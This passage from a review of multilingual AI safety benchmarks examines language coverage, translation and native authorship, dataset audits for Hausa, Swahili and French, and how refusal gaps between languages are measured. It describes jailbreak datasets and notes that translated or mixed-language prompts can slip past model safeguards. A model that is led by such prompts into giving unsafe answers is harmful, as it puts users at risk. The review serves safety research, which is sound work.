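| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 | 29,000 | Machine-translated | Whether guard models recognise harmful content |
| LinguaSafe | 12 | 45,000 | Native, translated and culturally adapted | Five domains of harm in 23 subtypes, plus over-refusal |
| M-ALERT | 5 | 75,000 | English, machine-translated | Six groups of harm with 32 subtypes |
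| BabelSafe | 12 (13 with Canadian French) | 51,000 | Written by language models from official rules | Whether guard models apply rules from each jurisdiction |

An earlier version of BabelSafe, called ML-Bench, had 56,000 items in 14 "languages", counting French and Canadian French separately. The revised version has 51,000 items in 13 language settings and still separates the two. Krasnodębska and colleagues would count them as one language.

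The sizes in the table are not directly comparable either, because some count each translation as a separate prompt. MultiJail's 3,150 prompts are 315 prompts in ten languages, and XSafety's 28,000 are 2,800 in ten languages. Aya Red-teaming's listed size is about a quarter of XSafety's, but it has more than twice as many different prompts because people wrote them separately in each language. Published descriptions use both ways of counting. For XSafety, Friedrich and colleagues report about 2,000 examples, while Ning and colleagues report 28,000.

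Secondhand descriptions of where prompts come from can also be wrong. Native speakers translated MultiJail, and most of XSafety was originally in Chinese, but Ning and colleagues describe both as machine translations of English benchmarks.

### How a language gets into a dataset

RTP-LX and PolyGuardPrompts are the two broadest datasets in the table. The other six (counting the first version of BabelSafe) cover 24 languages. English appears in all six, Arabic in five, and Chinese, French and Spanish in four each. Nine languages, including Portuguese and Turkish, appear in only one dataset. Swahili is the only language from sub-Saharan Africa, and its only data are MultiJail's 315 prompts, all translated from English.

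The way teams choose languages explains much of this pattern. Wang and colleagues wanted languages with many native speakers in which models could already hold a conversation. Friedrich and colleagues needed languages with good translation systems and capable multilingual judges, and they preferred to cover fewer languages in more depth. These criteria help produce a clean test, but they exclude the languages that models and translation software handle worst.

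BabelSafe has a different restriction: it can include a language only if an official body has published AI rules in it. Most of the languages in its first version are widely spoken in rich countries. Better translation software would not make Yoruba or Quechua eligible. Mustafa and Wu call this kind of problem institutional scarcity, and here the shortage is of government documents as well as research groups.

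Deng and colleagues deliberately included languages with little web text, but had to limit how many. In a preliminary study they machine-translated 15 prompts into 30 languages, but they kept only nine languages when they moved to 315 prompts and human translators. Fifteen prompts are too few to measure an unsafe-response rate precisely, so a team with a fixed budget can cover more languages only by testing each one less thoroughly.

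Newer work partly fills the regional gaps. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 Indic languages, spoken by more than 1.2 billion people, with 6,000 prompts about caste, religion, gender, health and politics. It appeared after both reviews had closed, so their counts understate current coverage of South Asia.

### Harms that exist in only one place

A dataset can also include a language but omit the harms its speakers care about. Translated datasets tend to do this because the same prompts have to make sense in every language. Wang and colleagues removed sentences tied to Chinese culture before translating XSafety, and asked the translators to adjust prompts that were no longer harmful in the target language. This made the ten languages easier to compare but left little content specific to any one of them.

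Aya Red-teaming gives some idea of how much such a procedure can leave out. The prompt writers labeled 34% of the prompts as local rather than global harms, including 49% of those in Filipino and 19% of those in Arabic. One Filipino prompt, for example, attacks the right to education of the Badjao, an Indigenous group in the Philippines. The share in English was 42%, so local harms are not limited to neglected languages. These shares depend on what the writers chose to write and how they understood the two labels, and don't estimate how often local harms occur in real conversations.

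### Which kinds of safety test exist outside English?

Outside English, researchers mostly test whether a model produces or permits harmful text. In the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, toxicity was the most common concern, covered by 21 of the 43 papers. More than 25 dealt with discrimination or bias in some form, three covered propaganda or conspiracy theories, and one covered intellectual property. Datasets divide these harms very differently, using up to 44 categories, so two datasets described as covering "crime" may have few subjects in common.

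Krasnodębska and colleagues combined the categories they found into 17 types of harm. One type, "Deception and fraud", refers to scams and social manipulation. None covers a model that deceives its users or developers, a model's capacity to help with a catastrophic attack, or an agent that takes harmful actions with software tools.

This doesn't show that such tests exist only in English. The agentic test that Onuoha and colleagues found, for example, has a Swahili part. The search used phrases such as "toxicity detection" and "bias mitigation", which a paper on deceptive models or agents might not contain. Röttger and colleagues included datasets on sycophancy and power-seeking and released a spreadsheet with details of every dataset, which anyone could use to check how many of the sycophancy and power-seeking datasets are in languages other than English.

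M-ALERT includes requests about biological, chemical and radioactive weapons, and tests whether a model answers them safely in five European languages. A dangerous-capability test instead measures whether the model knows enough to give someone real help. A model that refuses in Italian may still have that knowledge, and a model without it could fail the refusal test by giving a willing but useless answer.

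Refusal tests differ in the kinds of prompts they include. Of the datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, only 30% explicitly include adversarial prompts, which are written to disguise a request or persuade the model to ignore its safeguards. A dataset without them measures how a model responds to plain requests and may reveal little about how it handles determined misuse. LinguaSafe tests for over-refusal with ordinary prompts that a model might mistake for dangerous ones, and BabelSafe does so by pairing prompts that break a rule with similar ones that comply. MultiJail and Aya Red-teaming consist of harmful prompts, so they can't detect over-refusal.

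Images and speech are harder to survey. Röttger and colleagues excluded images, audio and code, so the 78.5% applies only to text. At least one multilingual image test exists, *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which pairs pictures with questions that make sense only with the picture. It began in English and was then translated, with people checking the results. In some items the danger comes mainly from the picture and in others mainly from the words, which could help to separate a failure to understand the language from a failure to recognise a dangerous image. For speech, MuTox covers the detection of toxic content, not whether a voice assistant refuses a harmful spoken request.

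### Are general benchmarks any more diverse?

About half of the safety datasets that cover a language other than English also include English (16 of 31, or 52%), and the share is similar for general benchmarks. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that presented labelled datasets for tasks such as classifying text or answering questions, excluding English-only benchmarks. English was still the most common language, with nearly 1,000 appearances, or about half of the papers. Chinese, Spanish, French and German came next, and all four are also among the ten most common languages in safety datasets.

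Safety researchers seem to rely on machine translation more than developers of general benchmarks do. Wu and colleagues found that 61.4% of general benchmarks used no translation, 13.2% used human translators, and about 19% used a named machine translation system or language model. Krasnodębska and colleagues name at least 14 papers out of 43, or about a third, that used machine translation for some or all of their data. Part of the difference comes from the selection of papers, because Krasnodębska and colleagues left out an unknown number of single-language benchmarks, which usually need no translation.

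Safety datasets also cover fewer of the less-studied languages. Massoud and Ahmadi found 210 languages in nine general multilingual benchmarks and 31 in the 143 safety datasets other than MultiTP. The comparison favours the general benchmarks, because all nine are multilingual and most of the safety datasets are not. Even so, a smaller language is more likely to have a test of how well models understand it than a test of whether they are safe in it.

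## How good is the test data behind a claim of language coverage?

Test data in less-studied languages is often sparse, poorly translated or hard to obtain, and this is seldom clear from a multilingual dataset's description. The closest inspection so far is Onuoha and colleagues' August 2026 audit of safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French.

### Auditing one language at a time

The audit assesses each language slice separately. A language slice is the part of a multilingual dataset in one language. Slices of the same dataset can differ in who wrote them, how many prompts they contain and whether a native speaker checked them, so careful work on one language is no evidence of careful work on another.

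For each slice, Onuoha and colleagues filled in 31 fields about its origin, size, harm categories, annotators, licence and availability. They compared the methods section of each paper with the online repository and, where they could, with the files themselves. In doing so they found errors in their own notes, such as listing a dataset under Hausa when it contains no Hausa. They then rated six kinds of gap.

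| Kind of gap | What goes wrong | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Supposedly native text turns out to be translated or machine-written | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Annotation | Annotators agreed little, or no one reports how often they agreed | Mixed | Severe | Moderate |
| Access | Files are missing, restricted or unlicensed | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Harm coverage | Whole types of harm are absent | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
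| Reuse | Several datasets contain the same texts | Mild | Severe | Mild |
| Measured quality | A single study reports lower quality in one language than in another | Partly below the study's threshold | Above the threshold | No comparison available |

Of the defects in the test data, only those in provenance and access clearly worsen from French to Swahili to Hausa. The amount of web text in a language is therefore a poor guide to the other defects.

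Explicit counting rules avoid inflating the totals. A dataset in two languages counts as one dataset with two slices, one for each language. A study that only re-tests old prompts doesn't count as a dataset, and a collection that relabels existing texts counts once, without counting its sources again. Under these rules, the 21 resources contain 20 datasets and 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. These totals are still slightly too high because they include a Hausa dataset that its creators announced but never released.

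The audit's main weakness is that only one person rated each slice. The team discussed doubtful cases together, but without a second, independent rating, there is no estimate of how often another reader would have disagreed. This matters most for the line between "moderate" and "severe". Facts such as the number of files in a repository are easier to check, and the team published its records and reasons for every slice.

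### Hausa and Swahili in the same pipeline

The most precise figures in the audit come from *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for guard models in ten African languages. It started from English questions by African health workers, teachers, lawyers and other professionals. A language model turned each question into a short policy, a set of rules for how a chatbot should respond. Two other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated the policies and conversations.

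An automatic scorer then rated the translations. Abdullahi and colleagues set the lowest acceptable score at 70% after asking one native speaker each of Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo to read 20 examples. The conversations scored 96.99 in Swahili and 93.31 in Hausa. The policies averaged 93.30 in Swahili but 66.37 in Hausa, below the threshold.

Both languages went through the same steps and received the same amount of checking, so Onuoha and colleagues treat this as a controlled comparison and conclude that equal treatment can produce unequal data. Their criticism of the release of Hausa material that scored below the threshold is only partly fair, because Abdullahi and colleagues removed every test pair in which the policy or the conversation failed to score above 70%. This cut the Hausa test set from 468 pairs to 278 and kept all 435 Swahili pairs. The 1,656 Hausa training pairs are a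 greater concern, because Abdullahi's team scored only the test data.

The full results also suggest that the comparison is less controlled than it appears.

| Language | Country of the questions | Average policy score | Test pairs before filtering | Test pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ewe | Ghana | 95.33 | 345 | 345 |
| Akan | Ghana | 94.70 | 313 | 313 |
| Swahili | Kenya | 93.30 | 435 | 435 |
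| Zulu | South Africa | 82.85 | 344 | 318 |
| Xhosa | South Africa | 69.68 | 391 | 263 |
| Hausa | Nigeria | 66.37 | 468 | 278 |
| Luganda | Uganda | 62.08 | 166 | 74 |
| Yoruba | Nigeria | 54.32 | 317 | 144 |
| Nyanja | Malawi | 48.61 | 144 | 39 |
| Igbo | Nigeria | 42.62 | 388 | 98 |

The questions for each language seem to come from a single country, so the Hausa and Swahili translations are based on different English texts. All three Nigerian languages scored below 70 and both Ghanaian languages scored above 94. Something about the Nigerian policies, such as their length or complexity, may therefore explain part of Hausa's low score.

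The scorer may also be unreliable in its weaker languages. Ewe had the highest policy score, yet when the policies stayed in English, the models under test misjudged 41% of Ewe conversations, compared with 19% of Swahili ones. Either the models are weak in Ewe or the scorer missed bad translations, and no Ewe speaker checked the translations.

### Harms with no native-authored data

Onuoha and colleagues sorted the datasets' contents into six types of harm and checked whether any of the text was written by native speakers or collected from their posts.

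| Type of harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None of any kind | Culturally adapted translations only | Native |
| Sexual content | Translations only | Culturally adapted translations only | Native |
| Extremism | None of any kind | Native, partial | Translations only |
| Misinformation | Machine-written or translated only | Native | Translations only |

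Onuoha and colleagues found no native data on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. For self-harm in Hausa, they found no translated data either. People often use euphemisms for both subjects, so prompts translated from English are likely to miss how Hausa and Swahili speakers raise them. The audit located datasets by following citations and running targeted searches, and Onuoha and colleagues think they probably missed some.

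Swahili has native data on misinformation because researchers collected tweets about an election, while French has only translated data. Whether a language has native data can depend more on what local researchers had reason to study than on the language's general resources.

Counting native slices alone would hide these gaps. Five of the seven Hausa slices are native, compared with three of the eight French ones. But three of the five native Hausa slices deal with hateful or offensive speech, and another labels only whether a tweet is positive or negative. The fifth has 14 test items written by one author, and no other native speaker reviewed them.

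### Repeated tweets, weak labels and missing files

Swahili has more slices than French partly because several of its slices contain the same tweets. AfriHate, a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages, took its Swahili tweets from three earlier collections and relabelled them. Another team merged the same three collections into a dataset of 101,014 items on political hate speech. Counting that dataset as new material would roughly quadruple the apparent amount of Swahili data in the audit. Because of this overlap, the two datasets are not independent tests of a model.

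The new labels add information because they record how different annotators judged the same text. But text collected for another purpose may be a poor source. One sentiment dataset in the audit lacks much of what a safety researcher would need because offensive posts were deleted during collection.

Only six of the 25 slices have a published measure of how often annotators agreed in that language. The two Hausa figures are fairly good (kappa of 0.66 and 0.75), while the Swahili figures range from 0.13 to about 0.55. The lowest comes from a project that asked Kenyan fact-checkers to decide whether passages were derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the categories didn't match distinctions the fact-checkers would make. This is plausible, though the passages may simply have been hard to judge.

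Some teams have a good reason not to measure agreement between annotators. Measuring it requires at least two people to read the same abusive text, so limiting repeat labelling reduces annotators' exposure. In a language with few annotators, however, this can leave the smallest datasets with the least checking.

A published dataset may also be smaller than described, or unavailable. The paper for the jailbreak benchmark TukaBench reports 986 Hausa prompts, but the auditors found only 300 online. The NaijaOffens repository lists 17,150 labelled tweets but links to a folder that doesn't exist.

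### Scores for whole benchmarks

Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026, 27 of them for safety and 10 for general abilities such as answering questions. They scored each on up to nine dimensions, from 0 for little or no attention to 2 for systematic treatment. Their review isn't fully independent of the audit, because Mustafa mentored the audit team. The table gives the averages for the safety benchmarks.

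| Dimension | What earns a 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Results for each language | A full breakdown with analysis | 1.44 |
| Scarcity of text | A method for dealing with it | 1.33 |
| Native data | Text that is mostly native in origin | 1.07 |
| Cultural adaptation | Design for the local setting from the outset | 0.96 |
| Over-refusal | A measured error rate on harmless input | 0.93 |
| Local harm categories | Categories derived locally | 0.81 |
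| Community validation | Participation by speakers throughout the design | 0.78 |
| Practical use | Use in a live service | 0.78 |
| Dialect and code-switching | Systematic testing of either | 0.44 |

The highest average, for per-language results, is misleadingly low. It includes seven safety benchmarks that scored 0 because they cover only one language and had nothing to break down. The other 20 average 1.95, so nearly all multilingual safety benchmarks publish separate results for each language. The more serious problems are in how their creators produce the data.

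Only seven of the 27 safety benchmarks focus mainly on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten general benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu infer that native data collection in these languages is more established in general testing than in safety testing. Their own scores for native data don't support this, because the safety benchmarks averaged higher (1.07) than the general ones (0.90). The general benchmarks are also a small group used to illustrate methods, and most come from projects on African, Indian or Latin American languages, so nine out of ten is not an estimate for general benchmarks as a whole.

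Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Wu independently rescored 12 of them from summaries of the papers. They gave the same score in 51% of cases, with a kappa of 0.43, which is only moderate agreement. Their scores were within one point in 92% of cases, but this is a weak test because the scale runs from 0 to 2, so they would fail it only if one gave a 0 and the other a 2.

After rechecking the papers, they changed 18 of the 98 scores they had compared. At that rate, a second scorer would have led to about 40 changes among the other 215. They later sharpened the definitions and applied them to every benchmark, but they report no new agreement figure.

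Small differences between the averages and one-point differences between two benchmarks are therefore meaningless. The low average for local harm categories is more trustworthy because the scorers agreed well on that dimension (0.71). The scorers agreed poorly on native data (0.21), and some of those scores are hard to reconcile with the definitions. MultiJail received a 1, the score for a mixture of native and other data, although native speakers translated all its prompts from English. The Arabic benchmark AraSafe also received a 1, although Mustafa and Wu present it as an example of native authorship.

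Agreement on dialect and code-switching was just as low. The average score could be wrong by a few tenths, but 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks scored 0, so many scores would have to change before dialect and code-switching looked well covered.

### What translation gets wrong, and what it costs

Translation gives every language the same prompts at low cost, but some translation errors are specific to safety data. Mustafa and Wu report that when the SafetyBench team used ChatGPT to translate their Chinese and English test, it refused to translate some unsafe text and altered other passages. The team switched to a commercial translation service, but still left the sensitive topics category out of the comparison because suitable answers to political questions differed between the two languages.

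Ning and colleagues measured how much revision reduced errors in the translated prompts of LinguaSafe. Google Translate or a language model first translated English prompts. A language model then checked each translation for accuracy, local fit and preservation of the harmful intent, and rewrote the poor ones. Human annotators reviewed and corrected the results. In samples from the two languages with the least web text, the whole process reduced the share of prompts with errors from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay.

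These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the automatic steps and how much from the annotators. After both, about one in eight Bengali prompts still contained an error. The errors may also include failures to adapt a prompt to local culture, an adaptation that a plain translation would not attempt.

Professional checking can be inexpensive. Wang and colleagues paid $3,000 to have XSafety proofread, or roughly 12 cents per translated prompt. They then inspected a tenth of the data and passed more than 99% of that sample. They acknowledge that an accurate translation may still fail to represent harm in the culture concerned.

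Machine translation alone is far cheaper. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026) translated seven English test collections into 11 languages, including Bengali, Persian and Thai but no African language other than Arabic. Five collections contain safety prompts or conversations, and two contain mathematics problems. The team used a small OpenAI model and estimated that about 23,000 translations cost $97, excluding the cost of choosing a method and making later repairs.

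Their checks found problems that a file-format test would miss. In 274 cases (1.2%), the text was still in English. The team also used another language model to classify prompts as harmful or benign without seeing the other versions. Of the prompts it classified as harmful in English, it classified 6.7% as benign after translation, ranging from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian.

The judge misclassified 11% of the English originals, so its verdicts on some prompts would have changed however good the translations were. The 6.7% figure therefore isn't the share of prompts that lost their harm in translation. The judge's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower on translations than on English, which Al Sahili and colleagues take as a rough guide to the effect of translation. When the same judge compared the translations with their originals side by side, it rated 99.6% as keeping the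 original's intent or mathematical content.

That near-perfect score is hard to interpret without human readers, because language models tend to grade leniently. The planned human check covers 15 items per language, ten of them about safety, and is not finished. For now, the study is good evidence that translation at this scale is cheap and that simple failures are easy to detect. It does not show how often a fluent translation changes the request in a prompt.

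### What native authorship adds

Prompts written by native speakers can include situations that would not appear in a translated test, such as a Bengali version of an American ethics test. For BengaliMoralBench, 30 Bengali speakers wrote 3,000 items, including some on good manners during power cuts and on the difference between voluntary charity and zakat, the almsgiving that Islam requires.

Building multilingual test data is expensive and hard to organise. AfriHate needed more than 20 institutions and outside funding. Even adapting English prompts can be costly. RTP-LX paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour across 28 languages.

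Prompts written by native speakers may not represent everyone who speaks the language. AraSafe contains 12,000 prompts from 110 Arabic speakers in eight countries, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt, according to Mustafa and Wu. A model could do well on AraSafe and still handle Moroccan or Iraqi usage badly. In some of AfriHate's languages, fewer than 200 examples are hate speech, which is too few for a detailed comparison.

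Text that people originally wrote in a language can also be unsuitable for a safety test. Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) found in *IndoSafety* that the Indonesian part of a dataset extracted automatically from the web consisted largely of news about deaths, accidents and other bad events. Ning and colleagues used two existing guard models to select harmful native posts from forums and social media, so a Malay insult that those models fail to recognise never enters the benchmark.

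Mustafa and Wu write that native-authored benchmarks consistently reveal weaknesses that translated ones miss, and cite LinguaSafe and IndoSafety. However, both benchmarks mix native and translated material. For IndoSafety's first test set, Azmi and colleagues wrote 321 prompts by hand and used a language model to expand them to 1,042, which native speakers then checked. The remaining 1,472 prompts in that set are edited translations from English. For Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau, the team machine-translated a sample of the Indonesian prompts and had native speakers correct the translations.

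A fair comparison of translated and localised prompts needs both versions of the same request. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, built such pairs in Hausa, Swahili, Twi and Amharic. Native speakers corrected a machine translation of each English prompt, then rewrote it in terms that would be natural in their community while keeping the harmful intent. In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the rewriting changed internal activity in different directions depending on the language and the model. The study did not examine the models' answers, so local wording may still change how often a model refuses. But the result counts against assuming that a localised prompt is always a harder test.

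### Who decides what counts as harmful?

A team can write every prompt in Indonesian and still test only the harms on an American list. Mustafa and Wu cite CultureGuard as an example of shallow adaptation. Its creators replaced references to US Social Security numbers with references to Aadhaar, India's identity number, but kept the original categories.

Azmi and colleagues made similar substitutions in their general prompts, then added seven categories of harm specific to Indonesia. These cover ethnic and cultural practices, disputed history, Indonesian people and organisations, religion, the supernatural, regional separatism, and misuse of Pancasila, the state philosophy. A response counts as harmful if, for example, it presents a supernatural claim as scientific fact or uses Pancasila to justify discrimination.

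Local categories can be contentious too. IndoSafety treats support for regional separatism as a harm and refusal as the correct response, but some people in the regions concerned might disagree. A benchmark can therefore reflect a country's official position but not the views of all its language communities.

Some benchmarks base their harm categories on laws and institutions. *BabelSafe* (2026) takes its categories from official AI rules, while *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) uses local institutions, online platforms and laws to define 25 types of harm for each country. These sources make the categories easy to trace, but they may be less useful for harms that the authorities ignore or commit.

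The evidence that local content helps a test expose unsafe behavior is at most suggestive. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers in 53% of cases on FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark that includes values such as harmony and benevolence, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% on two other Chinese benchmarks. But FLAMES also used more adversarial prompts, so the difference can't be attributed to culture alone.

### Dialects and mixed languages

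Most safety benchmarks use only the standard written form of a language, although many people write to chatbots in dialect or mix languages in one sentence. Of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu scored, only three treat such variation as central. Two come from Singapore, and the third, CSRT, studies mixed-language prompts mainly as a form of attack.

*Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents RabakBench, one of the Singaporean benchmarks, with more than 5,000 examples in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Singlish is an English-based creole that draws on Malay, Tamil and the Chinese language Hokkien, so separate tests in standard English and Malay would not cover it. Chua and colleagues began with unsafe text from the web, used language models to generate and label more, and had people verify the translations.

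A test that leaves out mixed-language text can also miss errors on harmless messages. The CSRT paper tested a filter that blocks text to which a model assigns low probability, and the filter rejected 97.9% of harmless mixed-language queries.

IndoSafety includes 500 prompts in formal Indonesian and 500 matching prompts in everyday Indonesian. A language model generated the everyday versions, and native speakers then edited them. Matching the prompts makes the two varieties easy to compare, but the prompts may differ from what people type spontaneously.

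The African-language datasets in the audit by Onuoha and colleagues do better here than the French ones. Four slices include code-switching, three between Swahili and English and one between Hausa and English. None includes Hausa in Ajami, the Arabic-based script that some Hausa speakers use.

The language label on a slice can be misleading, however, when the text mixes languages. In the Kenyan hate-speech data that the audit lists under Swahili, only about 8% of the passages are purely in Swahili. The election dataset has 6,345 tweets that mix Swahili and English and 211 in Swahili alone. It works well for testing how a model handles political talk on Kenyan social media, but a test in Swahili alone would have only the 211 tweets.

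## How is a difference in safety between languages measured, and what distorts it?

Most studies measure a safety gap by giving a model the same harmful prompts in two languages. The result depends on the model, but also on the translation, the judge and the number of prompts.

### The plain comparison

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) used software to translate 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests in English, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered in all six languages, and a guard model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The analysis covered 75 of the requests, leaving out those about copyright because they turned out to measure the model's capability instead of its safety.

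English drew no unsafe answers. The other languages each drew between five (Tagalog) and eight (Swahili and Bengali), or 6.7% to 10.7%. Together they drew 35 unsafe answers out of 375, or 9.3%. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 tries.

However, that calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, even though they come from the same 75 prompts. The evidence for any single language is weaker. In Tagalog, the answers to five prompts went from safe to unsafe and none went the other way. A split that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time, while the eight-to-none split in Swahili would occur less than 1% of the time. The rates are also too imprecise to rank the two languages, with 95% intervals of roughly 3% to 15% for Tagalog and 5% to 20% for Swahili.

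Larger tests have the same problem, because only the prompts whose outcome changes show whether a model became more or less safe. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) made 20 comparisons between models' answers to original prompts and their answers to reworded or translated versions. The typical comparison had only 26 changed outcomes, enough to reliably detect a difference only if about 78% or more of the changes went in the same direction. A result of "no significant difference" between two languages is therefore weak evidence that a model is equally safe in both. Six of the comparisons were statistically significant, and all but one of those showed fewer unsafe answers to the changed prompts. The exception was GPT-4o-mini in Chinese, where 24 answers became unsafe and two became safe.

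### What a single rate mixes together

More prompts reduce the noise but don't remove the other influences on the rate, each of which can widen or narrow the measured gap.

| Influence | How it can enlarge the gap | How it can shrink or reverse the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model's general safety | A moderately safe model has room to get worse | A model that refuses nearly everything has little room to change |
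| The hardness of the prompts | Borderline prompts tip easily from safe to unsafe | Very easy prompts get a refusal in every language |
| Language comprehension | The model grasps the task but misses that it is harmful | The model misunderstands and gives a useless answer, which counts as safe |
| Translation error | Softer wording hides the harm from the model, but the judge still counts the answer as unsafe | Garbled wording leaves the model nothing harmful to answer |
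| The judge's error | The judge flags harmless answers in the other language | The judge misses harmful answers in the other language |
| Sampling noise | A few unlucky answers raise the other language's rate | A few lucky answers lower it |

### A model borrowed from exams

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these influences statistically. They used item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Here each test-taker is a language model, each question is a harmful prompt, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

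Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on the 315 MultiJail prompts, each in ten languages. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, making 61 configurations in all, and collected ten responses from each configuration to every prompt in every language, for a total of 1.9 million. GPT-5.2 scored the responses from 1 (full compliance) to 5 (safe refusal). The analysis excluded the 0.7% of responses that were missing or invalid and counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe.

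The probability of a safe answer is then

P(safe) = sigmoid(a × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 0.5, large positive numbers approach 1, and large negative numbers approach 0.

| Term | Meaning | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| a | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | One prompt, in every language |
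| θ (theta) | The model's basic safety | One model, in every language |
| δ (delta) | How much safer or less safe the model is in this language than in English | One model in one language |
| β (beta) | The prompt's hardness in English | One prompt, in every language |
| γ (gamma) | The language's overall difficulty | All models and prompts in one language |
| τ (tau) | The extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | One prompt in one language, for all models |

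English is the reference language, so its δ, γ and τ are zero. For a prompt with a = 1 and β = 0.5 and a model with θ = 2, the bracket equals 1.5 in English, and the probability of a safe answer is 0.82. In another language with δ = 0, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.9, the bracket falls to 0.3 and the probability to 0.57.

The probability of an unsafe answer therefore rises from 18% to 43%. For a much safer model, with θ = 5, the same extra difficulty raises it only from 1.1% to 3.6%. The second increase is a tenth of the first in percentage points, although the language and the prompt are equally difficult for both models. A model's general safety thus affects the measured gap between languages, even when both languages are tested on the same model with the same prompts.

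### How the terms come apart

A single answer can't show which term caused a failure, but patterns across models and prompts can help identify it, because the terms differ in how widely they apply. If every model fails on one prompt in Swahili, the likely cause is τ. If one model fails on many Swahili prompts and the others don't, the likely cause is δ.

Patterns alone can't always separate γ from τ. If every prompt were harder in Swahili by the same amount, the formula would fit equally well with a higher γ or with a higher τ for every prompt. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by choosing as anchors the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages and holding their τ close to zero. They also built in the assumption that most other values of τ would be near zero unless the data showed otherwise.

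They tested this procedure on simulated data in which they knew which prompts changed between languages. It worked well when roughly as many prompts became easier as became harder. When half of the prompts became harder and none became easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were altered prompts, which is worse than choosing at random. So the method is least reliable in the case that most worries safety researchers, where safeguards weaken for a large share of prompts at once. The fitted probabilities could still be accurate, but the analysis might attribute failures on particular prompts to the language in general.

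Adding 0.2 to every model's δ in Swahili and 0.2 to γ also leaves all the predictions unchanged. The formula therefore gives the same predictions whether a language is hard for models or these models all happen to be weaker in it, and the split between δ and γ depends on the assumptions used in the fitting.

### What the analysis found

English had the highest unsafe-response rate of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Many configurations are the same model at a different setting, so a fairer count is six models out of 16. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier studies would predict.

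Grok gave unsafe responses 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of this difference came from the versions that answer without a reasoning stage, which had rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Grok's rates were high enough to make English the least safe language in the average over all configurations, so that average reflects the mix of models in the study more than the safety of English.

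Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, with one answer per prompt, and English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53. They regard this as evidence that the result isn't limited to Grok or to MultiJail. It is reasonable evidence that reversals are common, particularly because most XSafety prompts were originally Chinese. But this group of 22 included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT configurations than the first, so which models are least safe in English seems to depend partly on the prompts.

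The reversal also occurs in an open model. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that Llama was most vulnerable in English, but the unsafe-response rate of Olmo, another open model, rose from 0% in English to 13.7% on translated HarmBench prompts.

**Translation quality.** Better translations tended to have slightly lower values of τ, but the correlation was only about −0.10, so translation quality explained around 1% of the variation in τ. This result may not hold for machine-translated datasets, because native speakers translated MultiJail and most of its prompts were good, so quality varied little. The automatic quality scores were poor substitutes for human judgement, correlating with native speakers' ratings at only 0.09 in Chinese and 0.29 in Bengali. The speakers' own ratings had almost no correlation with τ, but they covered only Chinese, Thai and Bengali.

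Bad translations strongly affected the results for a few prompts. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, and six of those were among the 50 prompts with the most extreme τ, compared with the two expected by chance. In one Bengali prompt, "hot-wire a car" became "warm a car", and in another, illegal drugs became medicine.

The car prompt also affects the conclusions about types of harm. Zhang and colleagues report that high values of τ cluster in physical harms such as theft and weapons. Among the 100 largest values, theft had the highest average, at 4.0. But the car prompt supplies seven of the 15 largest values in the study, and without it the average for theft drops to about 2.1, which is unremarkable. The finding for weapons doesn't depend on this prompt.

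**Culture.** Some accurate translations also had high τ values. Native speakers examined 30 of them and thought that 12 involved a cultural or conceptual mismatch, such as a reference to the FBI or US Social Security numbers. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues treat cultural mismatch only as a plausible explanation for the high values. The effect of local wording on safety varies by model. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, five of seven leading models gave fewer unsafe answers to culturally localised prompts than to the comparison prompts on HarmBench, but Apertus-8B and one version of Olmo gave more.

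In Javanese, Bengali and Swahili, models were more likely to refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next. English had the fewest such prompts. A test that collects one answer per prompt is therefore noisier in the languages where researchers most need precision. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the main pattern in the data accounted for 24% of the variation with one answer per prompt and 73% with ten.

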